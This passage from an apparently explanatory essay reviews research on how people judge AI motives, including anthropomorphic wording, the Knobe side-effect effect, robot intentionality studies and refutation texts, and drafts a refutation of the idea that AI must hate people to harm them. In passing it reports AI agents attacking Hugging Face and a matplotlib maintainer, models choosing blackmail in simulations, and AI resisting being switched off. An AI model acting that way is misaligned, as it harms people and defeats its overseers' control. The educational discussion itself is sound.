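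When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, with factors from 3.82 to 9.17. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers. The table gives the factors in favour of no effect for that measure and four others. A factor below 1 favours an effect.

| Opinion measured | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
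|---|---|---|---|
| People may lose control of AI | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
| The AI system itself is responsible for harm | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Safety testing works | 7.96 | 3.08 | 6.09 |
| AI is good for society | 8.21 | 6.64 | 5.32 |
| AI will match human teachers | 1.78 | 0.63 | 3.76 |

The results for language models, which are what most people now mean by AI, look less decisive than the combined figures. For the articles about language models, only seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the two most relevant to the malice account, loss of control and the system's own responsibility, were inconclusive. The factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible, which they decided partly by looking at the changes each set of articles produced. If they had expected effects half as large, the factor for loss of control would have been 1.09, which is no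 evidence either way. It therefore remains quite possible that wording has small effects on opinions about chatbots.

However, some of the rewriting made the test more favorable to the critics' theory, because it changed the articles' content as well as their style. The human-like articles mentioned stopping a superintelligence "from going rogue", where the other version had "ensuring predictable and reliable outcomes". Even so, readers' opinions did not clearly differ between the two versions.

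Earlier research points the same way. Hou and colleagues report that a study by Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found that human-like language did not affect people's trust in an AI system overall, though the effect may depend on the product and the wording. Trust is different from beliefs about motive, but it is one of the things critics most expect such language to inflate.

### Readers of a frightening text

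To check whether anything people read in a single sitting would change their opinions, Hou and colleagues gave 97 participants a different packet, called "Doomsday". It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on models that used blackmail in simulations.

These readers did change some of their views. Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, while it rose slightly in the other four groups (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The result for loss of control was inconclusive. It is also hard to interpret because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more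 extreme, and it fell least among those who read the frightening packet.

The participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and an AI model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. People who had read the Doomsday packet used more of them afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong but give a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is weak by their own definition, and in the next paragraph they describe a factor of 2.893 as weak. The tables in the appendix don't resolve the discrepancy because they leave out the writing task. Unless the printed number is a mistake, the finding is only suggestive.

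Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than style. That seems reasonable, but their Doomsday packet shows only that content can make people more pessimistic. The packet combined the two accounts of harm that a teacher would want to separate. According to one extract, AI systems might seek power as a means to an end, which is part of the indifference account. According to another, models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", which a newcomer could easily take as malice. Readers could have given the same answers whether they absorbed either account or both.

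None of the 13 measures covered why an AI system would do harm. The experiment also tested only one session, averaging 38 minutes including the questions. Years of headlines about what AI "wants" could have an effect even if half an hour of reading does not.

### Why rewording is not enough

Changing the wording alone probably won't correct the malice account. No experiment has tested this directly, but human-like wording had little measurable effect on related opinions, and Heider and Simmel's viewers saw the shapes in a wordless film as people. An AI agent that works around obstacles and resists interference will seem like a person however carefully a journalist describes it.

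Removing human words can make the indifference account harder to explain, because that account begins with a system pursuing something, and a phrase such as "exhibits patterns" leaves out what the system pursues. Describing AI as a tool causes a different problem, because it implies that someone is using the AI. The sentence "Someone used AI agents to break into Hugging Face" avoids treating the agents as people, but it is false and presents misalignment as misuse. Many Americans already tend to blame AI's harms on bad actors, and this wording would reinforce that tendency.

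It would make more sense to keep words for goals, always state the goal, and avoid words for feelings that nobody has evidence of. For example, "The controller wanted water for the cooling system, and the river didn't count towards its score" uses a human verb, but it explains why the river ran dry. "The system's outputs were harmful to the river" avoids human verbs but doesn't explain the harm, so a reader who believes the machine hated the river can go on believing it.

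## Intentionality bias and the judgement that harm was done on purpose

Someone who accepts that an AI system pursues a goal still has to decide whether it intended the harm it caused in pursuing that goal. Some psychologists think people have an intentionality bias, a tendency to judge actions as deliberate by default. If people have this bias and extend it to machines, they will tend to think that an AI system harmed someone on purpose, which is close to the malice account. Most of the evidence concerns human actions, although a few experiments have used stories about robots.

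### Is "on purpose" the default?

In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) gave people sentences about actions that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked which they were. The half who had to answer quickly called more of the actions intentional. In a second study, people described the actions in their own words, with no reminder that these might be accidents. They again favoured intentional readings, even for "She broke the vase".

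In the third study, Rosset looked for signs of mental effort. One group judged 12 sentences as intentional or unintentional, and another judged the same sentences as pleasant or unpleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional sentences. Rosset took this as a sign that they had thought harder about those sentences, because they had to overcome a first impression that the act was deliberate.

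According to this theory, people automatically judge every action to be intentional, but a slower process can override that judgement if they have the time and mental capacity. A later experiment found that drunk people also judged more actions intentional, which is consistent with the theory, although alcohol impairs many other things too. But *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reported that time pressure made no difference. Its participants were also faster and more consistent when responding to unintentional actions, the opposite of what we would expect if "intentional" were the default.

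Researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, tested the override more directly in two experiments published in 2025. Participants watched videos of a finger pushing down a key. The researchers told them that sometimes the person pressed the key and sometimes a mechanism underneath pulled the finger down. In fact, the mechanism had caused the movement, which was the same in every video. Some participants had to remember one digit or six digits while they decided which had happened. If overriding the default takes working memory, the people remembering six digits should have said "intentional" more often.

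The 42 people in the laboratory judged 62.5 percent of the movements intentional, and the 323 in the online version judged 61 percent intentional, so both groups leaned towards intention. Memory load did not reliably increase this tendency. In the laboratory, the averages were 62 percent with no digits to remember, 65 with one and 62 with six. Online they were 59, 61 and 63 percent, which is the predicted order, but such small differences could easily arise by chance. Online participants given six digits remembered them almost as well as those given one, so the task may not have strained them much, and nobody could check whether they were taking notes.

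The lean toward "intentional" may have been sensible, since people usually press keys on purpose in ordinary life. The Goldsmiths researchers suggest that the default could vary with context and experience. If so, people who know AI mainly from films may start with a different assumption from people who fix software for a living.

All this weakens the case for telling people to slow down and think before they judge an AI system's motives. That advice assumes that effort corrects a hasty first impression, and the evidence for this is now mixed. Slowing down probably does no harm, but it helps only if people have another explanation to consider. Someone who knows that the water controller's score left out the river can use an extra minute to work out why the river ran dry, but someone who has only ever heard of machines that hate people may well become more certain that the controller meant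 harm.

### The chairman who does not care

In the best-known experiment on judgements of intention, participants were under no time pressure. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story, which is reprinted in Cova's *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Knobe found that 82 percent of people said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

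Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again said that he didn't care about the environment, and this time it benefited. Only 23 percent of them said that he had helped it intentionally. People call a foreseen bad side effect intentional more often than a foreseen good one, which researchers call the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

Knobe had only 78 respondents, but the result has held up well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave a slightly shortened story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5 percent said the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5 percent in the help version. The gap was smaller among first-generation immigrants and larger among managers, but the version of the story affected answers far more than any characteristic of the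 respondents.

The chairman says plainly that he is indifferent to the environment. In the terms of the water controller, his score is 3a, with profit in place of cooling water and no term for the environment. People hear him say he doesn't care and still conclude that he did the damage on purpose. So when a teacher explains that a misaligned AI "doesn't care about us", listeners may believe this and still conclude that the AI means to hurt them.

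That is an inference from a story about a human being, and "intentionally" does not mean "out of hatred". Many respondents may have meant only that the chairman knew what would happen and went ahead, which is true. But Cova cites several studies in which people said the chairman wanted to harm the environment, although they did not think he wanted to help it in the other version. Those people had read something closer to ill will into a statement of indifference.

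A teacher can separate the two ideas by changing the chairman story. Suppose the vice-president returns with a second program that would harm the environment just as much but earn nothing. A chairman who hated the environment would be tempted to start it, while one who cared only about profit would have no reason to. This is the same test as the spare water in the controller example, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on what "intentionally" means.

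### What "intentionally" depends on

Researchers disagree about why the two versions of the story produce such different answers. One proposal is that people judge by what they think the chairman wanted, and call the harm intentional because they suspect he secretly wanted it. To test this, Guglielmo and Malle wrote a version in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment. People thought this chairman wanted to help about as much as the original chairman wanted to harm (average ratings of 3.67 and 3.55). Cova reports that 56 percent said the delighted chairman had helped intentionally, while 87 percent said the original one had harmed intentionally. The 56 percent is far above the 23 percent Knobe found for an indifferent helper, so desire clearly matters, but it does not explain the whole difference.

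Knobe's own explanation is moral. He argues that people compare the chairman's attitude with the attitude they think he ought to have. He ought to be reluctant to harm the environment. Indifference is more favourable to the harm than reluctance would be, so the harm counts as intentional. He also ought to be keen to help the environment, and indifference falls short of that, so the help doesn't count. Follow-up studies support this explanation, because differences in what people thought the chairman ought to feel statistically accounted for at least part of the gap in their answers. Other philosophers offer different moral explanations. One is that people blame someone for harm he merely foresaw but praise him only for good he aimed at, and that this affects what they call intentional.

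Many philosophers dislike moral explanations because they expect "intentionally" to describe the agent's state of mind, not the values of the person judging. Frank Hindriks has tried to satisfy both sides by proposing that a side effect counts as intentional when the agent believes it is a reason not to act but acts anyway, without caring about it. Cova discusses a hard case for such theories, in which a terrorist defuses a bomb to save his son and thereby saves a crowd of Americans he wants dead. The terrorist sees saving them as a reason not to defuse the bomb, yet only 23 percent of people said that he saved them intentionally. Hindriks replies that the terrorist did care, and acted with regret. On his theory, the chairman's indifference is part of what makes the harm intentional, so telling people that an AI system is indifferent could make them more likely to say it acted on purpose.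 This prediction deserves little weight for now, because Cova ran two new studies and concluded that the results count against the theory.

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. If the chairman had minded harming the environment, he might have rejected the program, so the harm depended on his attitude. If he had been eager to help the environment, he would still have started the helpful program, so his attitude made no difference. Quillien and German found that people's judgements about what caused an outcome show the same asymmetry as their judgements of intention, and that the two kinds of judgement are also closely correlated in everyday situations.

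If they are right, the indifference account itself gives people a reason to call AI harm intentional. The controller would not have drained the river under a different score, so a learner who fully understands the account could reasonably say that it drained the river on purpose. The teacher would be wrong to mark that answer as a misconception without asking what the learner meant.

### Is it only a way of blaming him?

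People might also say that the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" because denying it would seem to excuse him, even if they don't quite believe it was intentional. If so, giving them another way to condemn him should make the effect disappear.

Lindauer and Southwood reported in 2021 that people tended to agree with a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame. However, participants could have been agreeing with the blame and paying little attention to the rest of the statement.

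In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler separated judgements of intention from judgements of blame. They asked 67 people to rank four statements about the chairman, covering every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. About 52 percent ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first, against 21 percent for "not intentional but blameworthy", though he is equally blameworthy in both. In another study, 54 people first rated whether he was responsible and deserved blame, and then whether he had acted intentionally. None of them agreed that he was responsible and deserved blame but disagreed that he had acted intentionally. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited participants through advertisements for a free personality test, but the results are hard to explain if "intentionally" is just a way to express disapproval.

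In their remaining study, fifty people rated all four statements side by side. Exactly half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he did not, when each statement also blamed him. Sytsma and colleagues are divided about why. One possibility is that "intentionally" has a broad meaning, which requires only acting knowingly, and a narrow one, which requires wanting the result or choosing it as a means to something else. This fits earlier research by Nichols and Ulatowski, who asked people to explain their answers about the chairman. Those who said "intentionally" tended to mention what he knew, while those who said "not intentionally" tended to mention his motive.

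For teaching, the two meanings may matter more than the dispute about what causes the effect, because two people can disagree about whether an AI system acted "on purpose" while agreeing about everything it knew, pursued and did.

### Putting a robot in the chairman's place

Only a few researchers have looked for the side-effect effect in machines, and their results conflict. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, compared a human, a humanoid robot and an android, which is a robot made to look much more like a real person. They found the effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. They suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. They also found that existing explanations of the effect could not account for the android result.

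*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments comparing a robot with a human. When the stories described the agent's mental states, people rated the human's harmful acts as more intentional than the helpful ones, as usual. They saw no such difference for the robot, although they held it more responsible for harm than for help. When the researchers removed the mental descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people rated helpful acts as more intentional than harmful ones for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people choose a charitable explanation when nothing in the story points to a guilty state of mind.

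This makes wording look more important than it did in Hou and colleagues' experiment, where human-like language barely changed readers' general opinions about AI. The two results are compatible, since a person can judge one robot's act differently without changing their mind about AI as a whole. "It doesn't care about you" suggests the kind of guilty state of mind that the researchers removed from their stories. "Your interests didn't count towards its score" gives the same explanation less accusingly and may be better for a first lesson, though no one has compared the two.

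People may also be more likely to see intention in a robot's bad behaviour than in a person's. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, participants rated humans and robots similarly overall. But they rated negative behaviour as more intentional in the robot in three of four cases, and positive behaviour as more intentional in the human. The researchers took this to mean that people think humanoid robots are more inclined to malevolence. However, the study used only four examples of bad behaviour, and the result is hard to reconcile with the studies that found no side-effect effect for a robot.

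Whether people think a robot made a mistake on purpose seems to depend on the kind of mistake. *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reviews experiments in which robots that cheated at games gave people a much stronger impression of intent, while people put an obviously mechanical failure down to a design glitch. In another experiment, people thought that a robot called Pepper had chosen its actions even after learning that someone else had programmed them. So telling people that a machine only follows its programming may not stop them from thinking it acted on purpose. Esposito and colleagues point out that nobody had yet compared a human-looking robot and a mechanical-looking one making the same error. AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face have no body, and these experiments give little idea of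 how people would judge them.

### Knowing about harm and wanting it

In the machine experiment most useful for the malice account, Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked about knowledge and desire separately. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with AI that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

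Participants rated the action as equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They also gave broadly similar ratings for how far Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants agreed, including when Jarvis was the robot. They showed no particular preference for more cautious wordings, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say that a robot knows something. That may be too strong, because people can agree with several loosely similar statements without thinking about how they differ.

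However, average agreement that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater was below the midpoint of the scale in every version, whether Jarvis was a robot or a human. People were willing to think the robot reckless, in the sense of knowingly running a risk, but on average they did not think it wanted to do harm. This is encouraging for anyone who teaches the indifference account, because it shows that people can distinguish recklessness from a desire to harm when a question prompts them to. They did not separate the two entirely, since agreement that Jarvis wanted the pollution was higher when Jarvis knew about it.

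Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real disaster people look for a human to hold responsible, and so play down the machine's guilt. This would fit the FrameWorks interviews, in which Americans tended to blame AI's harms on bad actors. However, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and a robot in a potato field is very different from an AI system that breaks into companies, so people might be less forgiving of a system they already found frightening.

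### Four questions in place of one

The question of whether an AI caused harm on purpose combines at least four questions. Did it expect the harm (foresight)? Was the harm its goal, or a means it chose to reach one (intention in the narrow sense)? Did it want people to suffer as an end in itself (desire to harm)? Did it give the harm too little weight when choosing what to do (lack of concern)? The malice account is mainly about the desire to harm.

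The answers for a misaligned AI depend on the system. The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer seems to have chosen harm as a means, whereas the water controller dried up the river as a by-product. When asked, Claude Mythos 5 could often say that its attack would harm a real person, while the water controller has no concept of fish. Storms and viruses don't make choices, so "indifferent" describes them only loosely. Unlike a storm, a capable AI system might look for a way around whatever people build to stop it.

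| Case | Foresight | Intention (narrow sense) | Desire to harm | Lack of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe's chairman | Yes, because the vice-president told him | No, although most people call the harm intentional | None stated, but some people infer it | Yes, in his own words |
| A storm | No | No | No | Only as a figure of speech |
| A flu virus | No | No, although natural selection has shaped it to spread | No | Only as a figure of speech |
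| A misaligned AI | Depends on the system | Sometimes, when harm is a means to its goal | Not needed for it to do harm | Yes, in that people's interests carry too little weight in its choices |

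## Texts and dialogues that state a misconception and refute it

A refutation text states a misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct account. Most textbook writing is expository text, which gives only the explanation. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives a short example of a refutation: many people believe the peregrine falcon is on the US government's list of endangered and threatened species, but this is false, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

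This format suits false claims, such as "AI would have to hate us to harm us", but not contested forecasts. The main experiments on refutation covered subjects such as evolution, the seasons and myths about learning, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

### How naming a mistake could help to correct it

Students who read Chi's textbook sentence about the heart kept their single-loop model. If the writer had named that model and said it was wrong, students would have been more likely to notice the contradiction.

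Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, summarise a more detailed explanation, the Knowledge Revision Components framework. It assumes that an idea stays in long-term memory once stored, and that reading about the subject can bring it back to mind. Mentioning the old idea right beside the correct one brings both to mind at once, which researchers call co-activation, and gives the reader a chance to notice that they conflict. The two ideas then compete whenever the subject comes up. A causal explanation helps the correct idea win by connecting it to other things the reader understands. The framework fits Shtulman and Valcarcel's finding that old intuitions still slow people down after they have learned the science.

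Telling readers which idea is wrong seems to matter. Asterhan and Resnick (2019) report in *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change* that learners do less well when they have to compare a correct and an incorrect account by themselves, particularly if they hold the misconception.

There is less direct evidence about what happens while people read. *The Nature of the Refutation Text Effect* (Broughton, Sinatra and Reynolds, 2010) describes an experiment with texts about the seasons. Readers spent less time on the refutation paragraph than others spent on the expository one, and still had fewer misconceptions afterwards, although they might be expected to slow down at the refutation if they had to work to resolve a conflict. In *Comprehension processes and outcomes with refutation and expository texts*, Diakidoy, Mouskounti and colleagues asked students to think aloud as they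 read about energy. The benefit of refutation showed more in what students had understood by the end than in how they read. Neither result rules out co-activation, which could be quick and effortless, but researchers have more evidence that refutation works than that it works through co-activation.

### Does repeating a myth make it stick?

Some researchers have worried that refuting a misconception could strengthen it, a result they call a backfire effect. Danielson and colleagues describe three versions. In the overkill effect, the writer gives so many counterarguments that the refutation becomes too complicated. In the worldview effect, readers defend a belief because it is tied to their identity. In the familiarity effect, repeating the myth makes it more familiar, and so easier to believe, or introduces it to people who had never heard of it.

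The familiarity effect is the most obvious worry when refuting misconceptions about AI. Few people in Civiqs' poll brought up a hostile machine unprompted, so a leaflet explaining that AI need not hate us to be dangerous might introduce the idea of a hostile machine to people who didn't already have it.

However, later evidence suggests that backfire effects are rare and small. Danielson and colleagues pooled experiments that compared refutation texts with other texts on the same subject, and found no sign of widespread backfire. One of their comparisons bears on the familiarity effect. Some experiments excluded people who already had accurate beliefs, while others let everyone take part. If naming a myth misled people who knew better, the average benefit of refutation should have been smaller in the experiments that included them. It was nearly the same, at 0.38 standard deviations with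 them and 0.36 without them. This is only modest reassurance, because the two groups of experiments differed in other ways and an average can hide a few readers who ended up worse off.

Leaving the myth out is also risky, because readers may already have met it elsewhere. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024) describes an experiment in which students read misinformation as well as an accurate text. Students in every group learned something, but those who read the misinformation and then a facts-only text did worst. Those who read a refutation, whether before or after the misinformation, had fewer misconceptions. Most adults have had some exposure to films about murderous machines, so they resemble the students who saw the misinformation first, and avoiding the subject of hatred would not protect them from an idea they already know.

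### How large the benefit is

Schroeder and Kucera combined 33 studies containing 44 separate comparisons, with 3,869 participants. In each comparison, one group read a refutation text and another learned the same general information without a refutation. Refutation readers scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average, which means the average refutation reader would outscore about 66 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no benefit. Five of the 44 comparisons favoured the other group, none by a statistically significant margin.

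The true benefit may be somewhat smaller. When Schroeder and Kucera adjusted for studies that might be missing because of disappointing results, the estimate fell to 0.28. Their other checks found little sign of publication bias, so they concluded that it was not a substantial concern. However, the average benefit was 0.45 in journal articles and only 0.11 in dissertations, which students generally have to submit whatever they find. That gap is a reason for more caution, though the dissertations supplied just six comparisons. The larger analysis by Danielson and colleagues found a narrower gap (0.39 in published work and 0.31 in unpublished work) that could easily be due to chance.

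That larger analysis covered 76 studies and 10,265 people. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other texts, and reduced inaccurate ones by about the same amount. They had no reliable effect on emotions or attitudes, though only seven studies measured each.

Both teams tested whether the benefit of refutation depends on factors such as the reader's age, the subject, the length of the text and the delay before the test. Apart from the type of publication in Schroeder and Kucera's analysis, they found none that mattered reliably. Even so, it seems that the benefit varies a good deal and that nobody has worked out why. Danielson and colleagues conclude that it varies little, but they also calculated that a new experiment's result for accurate beliefs would probably fall between −0.53 and 1.26. At the bottom of that range, the refutation text would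 do clearly worse than an ordinary one.

Danielson and colleagues also found no reliable difference between controversial and uncontroversial topics, but they counted zoology and science education among the controversial ones. Their result therefore gives people writing about AI little idea of how well refutation works when readers are in a heated public argument.

Danielson and colleagues discuss several objections to this research that Zengilowski and colleagues raised in a 2021 critical review. Most experimenters had used a single topic and one pair of texts, so a good result might be due to that particular text rather than to refutation in general. Nearly half of the articles reviewed covered the same half a dozen topics, including evolution, vaccines and Newtonian physics. Most experimenters had also tested people's beliefs beforehand, and a question about a myth may bring it to mind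 just as a refutation does. In a later experiment that Danielson and colleagues cite, only some participants took a test first. Those who did learned more, but refutation text still worked better than expository text.

Schroeder and Kucera found no support for the idea that people learn more from refutation texts simply because these tend to be longer than the texts researchers compare them with. In the 18 comparisons where the lengths differed by less than 10 percent, the benefit was 0.45, slightly above the overall average.

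### Two experiments with nearly identical texts

*Do Reading Goals Make a Difference for Refutation Text Effectiveness?* reports a preregistered experiment that isolated the effect of refutation unusually well. Its participants were 168 trainee teachers in Germany who all believed that people learn differently depending on which half of their brain is dominant. One group read a 177-word text that began by stating this belief and calling it incorrect. The other group read a 182-word text that was the same except that it began with two neutral sentences. The odds of giving up the belief were 3.4 times higher in the refutation group.

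That figure may overstate how well the refutation worked. Participants chose between two statements, one of which closely matched the sentence that the refutation text had just called incorrect. A reader who remembered that sentence could answer correctly without understanding anything about brains. Participants also had to justify their answers in writing, which is a better test. The odds of a correct justification were about 3.6 times higher after the refutation text, so readers had learned more than which statement was wrong. But across both groups, 54 percent of the justifications still contained a misconception, as did 22 percent of those from participants who had chosen the right statement.

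After a lesson on AI, people might also mark "AI could harm us without hating us" as true, then explain that it would harm us because it looked down on us. If they were tested only with a true-or-false question, they would be scored as having understood the lesson.

The researchers had told some participants to imagine reading for a course and others to imagine scrolling through social media for entertainment. Refutation helped both groups about equally, although the researchers had expected it to help the first group more. Whichever text they read, people who imagined reading for entertainment were more likely to change their minds. Nobody had predicted this, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment gives no reason to think that refutation works only on studious readers. It had no delayed test, so nobody knows how long the new beliefs lasted.

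Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, did include a delayed test, and they addressed the single-topic objection by using six science topics. The 95 undergraduates each read refutation texts on three topics and expository texts on the other three. The two versions were again nearly identical, but only the refutation text commented on the misconception. Participants judged whether each misconception was true before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

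| Text read | Believed before reading | Believed immediately after | Believed two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Some of the misconceptions returned within two weeks, but refutation remained more effective. Over the whole period, belief in the misconceptions fell by 32 percentage points with a refutation text and by 21 points with an expository one. The explanation alone therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the drop, although some of the 21 points could come from answering the same questions repeatedly. A writer with room for only the explanation or the refutation would probably do better to keep the explanation.

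Mason and Geller also asked how surprising and how confusing people found each text. Among people who started with the misconception, each extra point on the five-point surprise scale nearly tripled the odds of rejecting it immediately afterwards, and nearly doubled the odds two weeks later. Confusion made no reliable difference. Mason and Geller suggest that surprise might make people pay more attention, but people who have just discovered they were wrong will also say they were surprised. By Mason and Geller's figures, surprise accounts for less than a fifth of refutation's advantage. Writers therefore have little reason to look for shocking examples of AI behaviour when a clear one is available.

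Mason and Geller cite three other studies in which the early benefit had faded by the delayed test and beliefs had returned to where they started. Schroeder and Kucera's averages are more encouraging, at 0.39 for tests on the same day and 0.43 for tests between eight days and a month later, but only two of their comparisons involved a delay of more than a month.

### Misconceptions with many parts

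Much of the strongest evidence for refutation concerns isolated false beliefs, such as the idea that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Asterhan and Resnick point out that researchers have less often found that refutation helps with complex subjects like photosynthesis, where learners have to revise several connected ideas. In their own study, they tested refutation on evolution, where many people also have several connected ideas to revise.

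Their participants were 100 university students in Israel with no higher education in the natural sciences. One misconception was that animals change on purpose, so a student might write that some ducks managed to develop webbed feet because they needed to swim. The refutation text rejected this idea and two others, about how much members of a species differ and where the differences come from. These refutations were its only additions to the expository text, and they made it somewhat longer (525 words against 453 in Hebrew). The rest matched word for word.

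Asterhan and Resnick measured progress as a share of the improvement each student could still make. Immediately after reading, students given the refutation text had gained 43 percent of that possible improvement on average, while students given the expository text had slipped back by 2 percent. A week later the figures were 46 and 9 percent. The difference was 0.95 standard deviations, more than twice the average in either meta-analysis. Refutation readers were also more likely to improve when they had to explain in their own words how an unfamiliar trait had evolved, so they had learned more than how to recognise false statements.

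The result is encouraging for AI because these students gave up an explanation based on purpose, and the idea that AI would harm people out of malice is also based on purpose. The parallel is imperfect because natural selection has no goal, so a teacher can reject purpose outright, while a misaligned AI system does pursue a goal. The teacher has to explain that the system has a goal but doesn't hate people, and learners may find this finer distinction harder to retain.

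Half the students then worked in pairs, discussing and correcting wrong answers attributed to fellow students. A week later, these students did no better than refutation readers who had solved problems alone, although Asterhan and Resnick had expected the discussion to increase the benefit. Pairs were more likely to improve if they covered most of the main principles of evolution. A class discussion about whether AI could hate us might therefore add little unless it covers how a system selects its actions.

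Learners also need to use the correction when they meet the old idea somewhere else. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* (2021) reports three experiments in which people read refutations and then other texts written to bring the misconception back to mind. The misconception interfered less with their reading when the second text followed soon after the first, but this benefit did not carry over when more time passed. So someone who reads a good refutation of the malice account on Monday may get little help from it while watching a film about a vengeful robot on Saturday, even if they could still answer a direct question correctly.

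### Correction by conversation

Unlike someone writing a refutation for print, a tutor can ask people what they believe instead of guessing. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* describes a preregistered experiment on whether an AI chatbot could take the tutor's place. The 375 participants held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their own misconception with a chatbot that tried to correct it, some read a general textbook-style refutation, and some had a neutral conversation with a chatbot.

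The personalised chatbot conversation reduced belief in the misconception most, both immediately and ten days later. After two months, the conversation and the textbook refutation were equally effective, and both groups still believed the misconception less than people who had chatted about something neutral. The researchers suggest repeating such conversations at intervals, but they did not test this. A single conversation seems to work better than a page of text for some weeks, but the text does as well in the longer run and is far easier to check for errors.

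People in both chatbot groups reported more engagement and confidence than those who read the text, even though the neutral conversation did less to correct the misconception. Teachers should therefore be wary of judging a chatbot lesson by learners' enjoyment or confidence.

A chatbot that explained AI risk would itself be an AI system, so learners might take its friendly manner as evidence that AI is safe. It should probably point out that its politeness does not show what an AI system is in effect pursuing. The experiment offers no evidence on this, because its topics were psychological.

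### A refutation of the malice account

The following text of about 120 words applies the format to the belief that AI would have to hate us to harm us.

> People may assume that an AI system would have to hate us before it could harm us. That is wrong, because a system can do great harm without any ill will. Some AI systems choose whatever action scores highest on a measure of success. If the measure leaves out something people value, the system has no reason to protect it. For example, a system that divides water between a factory and a town might score points only for cooling the factory. It would send the factory all the water and leave the town's taps dry, not out of hatred, but because supplying the town earned no points. Making the system cleverer would not help the town, but changing what earns points might.

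The first sentence states the misconception once and briefly. Refutation texts often begin with "Many people believe", but no survey has established how many people hold this misconception, and the phrase could make it seem more common than it is.

The second sentence is the refutation. It says only that harm doesn't require ill will, not that AI is never malicious.

The rest is the explanation, which gives the mechanism in two general sentences and then an example. The earlier version of the controller example had a dry river. This one harms a town, because a reader who pictures AI attacking people could dismiss a dry river as a different problem. "Hatred played no part" refers back to the misconception so that the reader has both explanations in mind where they conflict. In the next sentence, the town's needs "earned no points", which avoids making the system sound like Knobe's uncaring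 chairman.

The last two sentences are for readers who think of AI harm as a glitch that better technology will fix. They also help readers predict which changes to the system would help the town and which would not.

This short text doesn't explain why a system might resist being switched off, so a reader could still believe that a machine starts out indifferent and turns vengeful when threatened. That belief needs a separate refutation. The text also doesn't address people who blame AI's harms on bad actors. For them, the writer could change the first two sentences to say that it is easy to assume somebody must intend the harm, and that this is wrong because a system can do harm that nobody wanted. The example would still work if the writer added that the system's designers meant well.

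Nobody has tested this text, but the experiment with trainee teachers suggests how to do it. One group would read the original, and another would read a version that replaces the first two sentences with neutral ones of similar length and omits "Hatred played no part". Two weeks later, both groups would predict what a different system would do, such as a hospital scheduler that scores points only for short waiting times, and explain why. Some participants should never have thought of AI as hateful. If more of these participants mentioned hatred after reading the refutation than after reading the neutral version, the familiarity effect would be a real problem for this subject.

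## Explaining the causal mechanism step by step

Mason and Geller's experiment suggests that most of the benefit of a refutation text comes from the explanation in it. Learners who read only a denial find out which idea to drop but don't get a causal explanation to reason with.

In *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* (2023), Chi describes a habit that makes denying a misconception a weak way to correct it. In interview studies, students confidently give a wrong explanation, readily drop it when the interviewer challenges it, and then offer another wrong one. Chi thinks this happens because both explanations come from the same underlying picture of how things are caused. For example, a student who gives up the idea that the queen tells ants where to find food might next suggest that an older ant does.

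People who attribute AI risk to malice could do the same. If told that an AI system would not hate us, they may suggest that it would despise us, envy us, or want revenge. A teacher could go on denying such motives indefinitely, but learners who can see how the harm would happen don't need any of them to explain it.

That argument is plausible, but the experiments below don't test it directly. None of them compared a causal explanation with a bare denial, and none was about AI.

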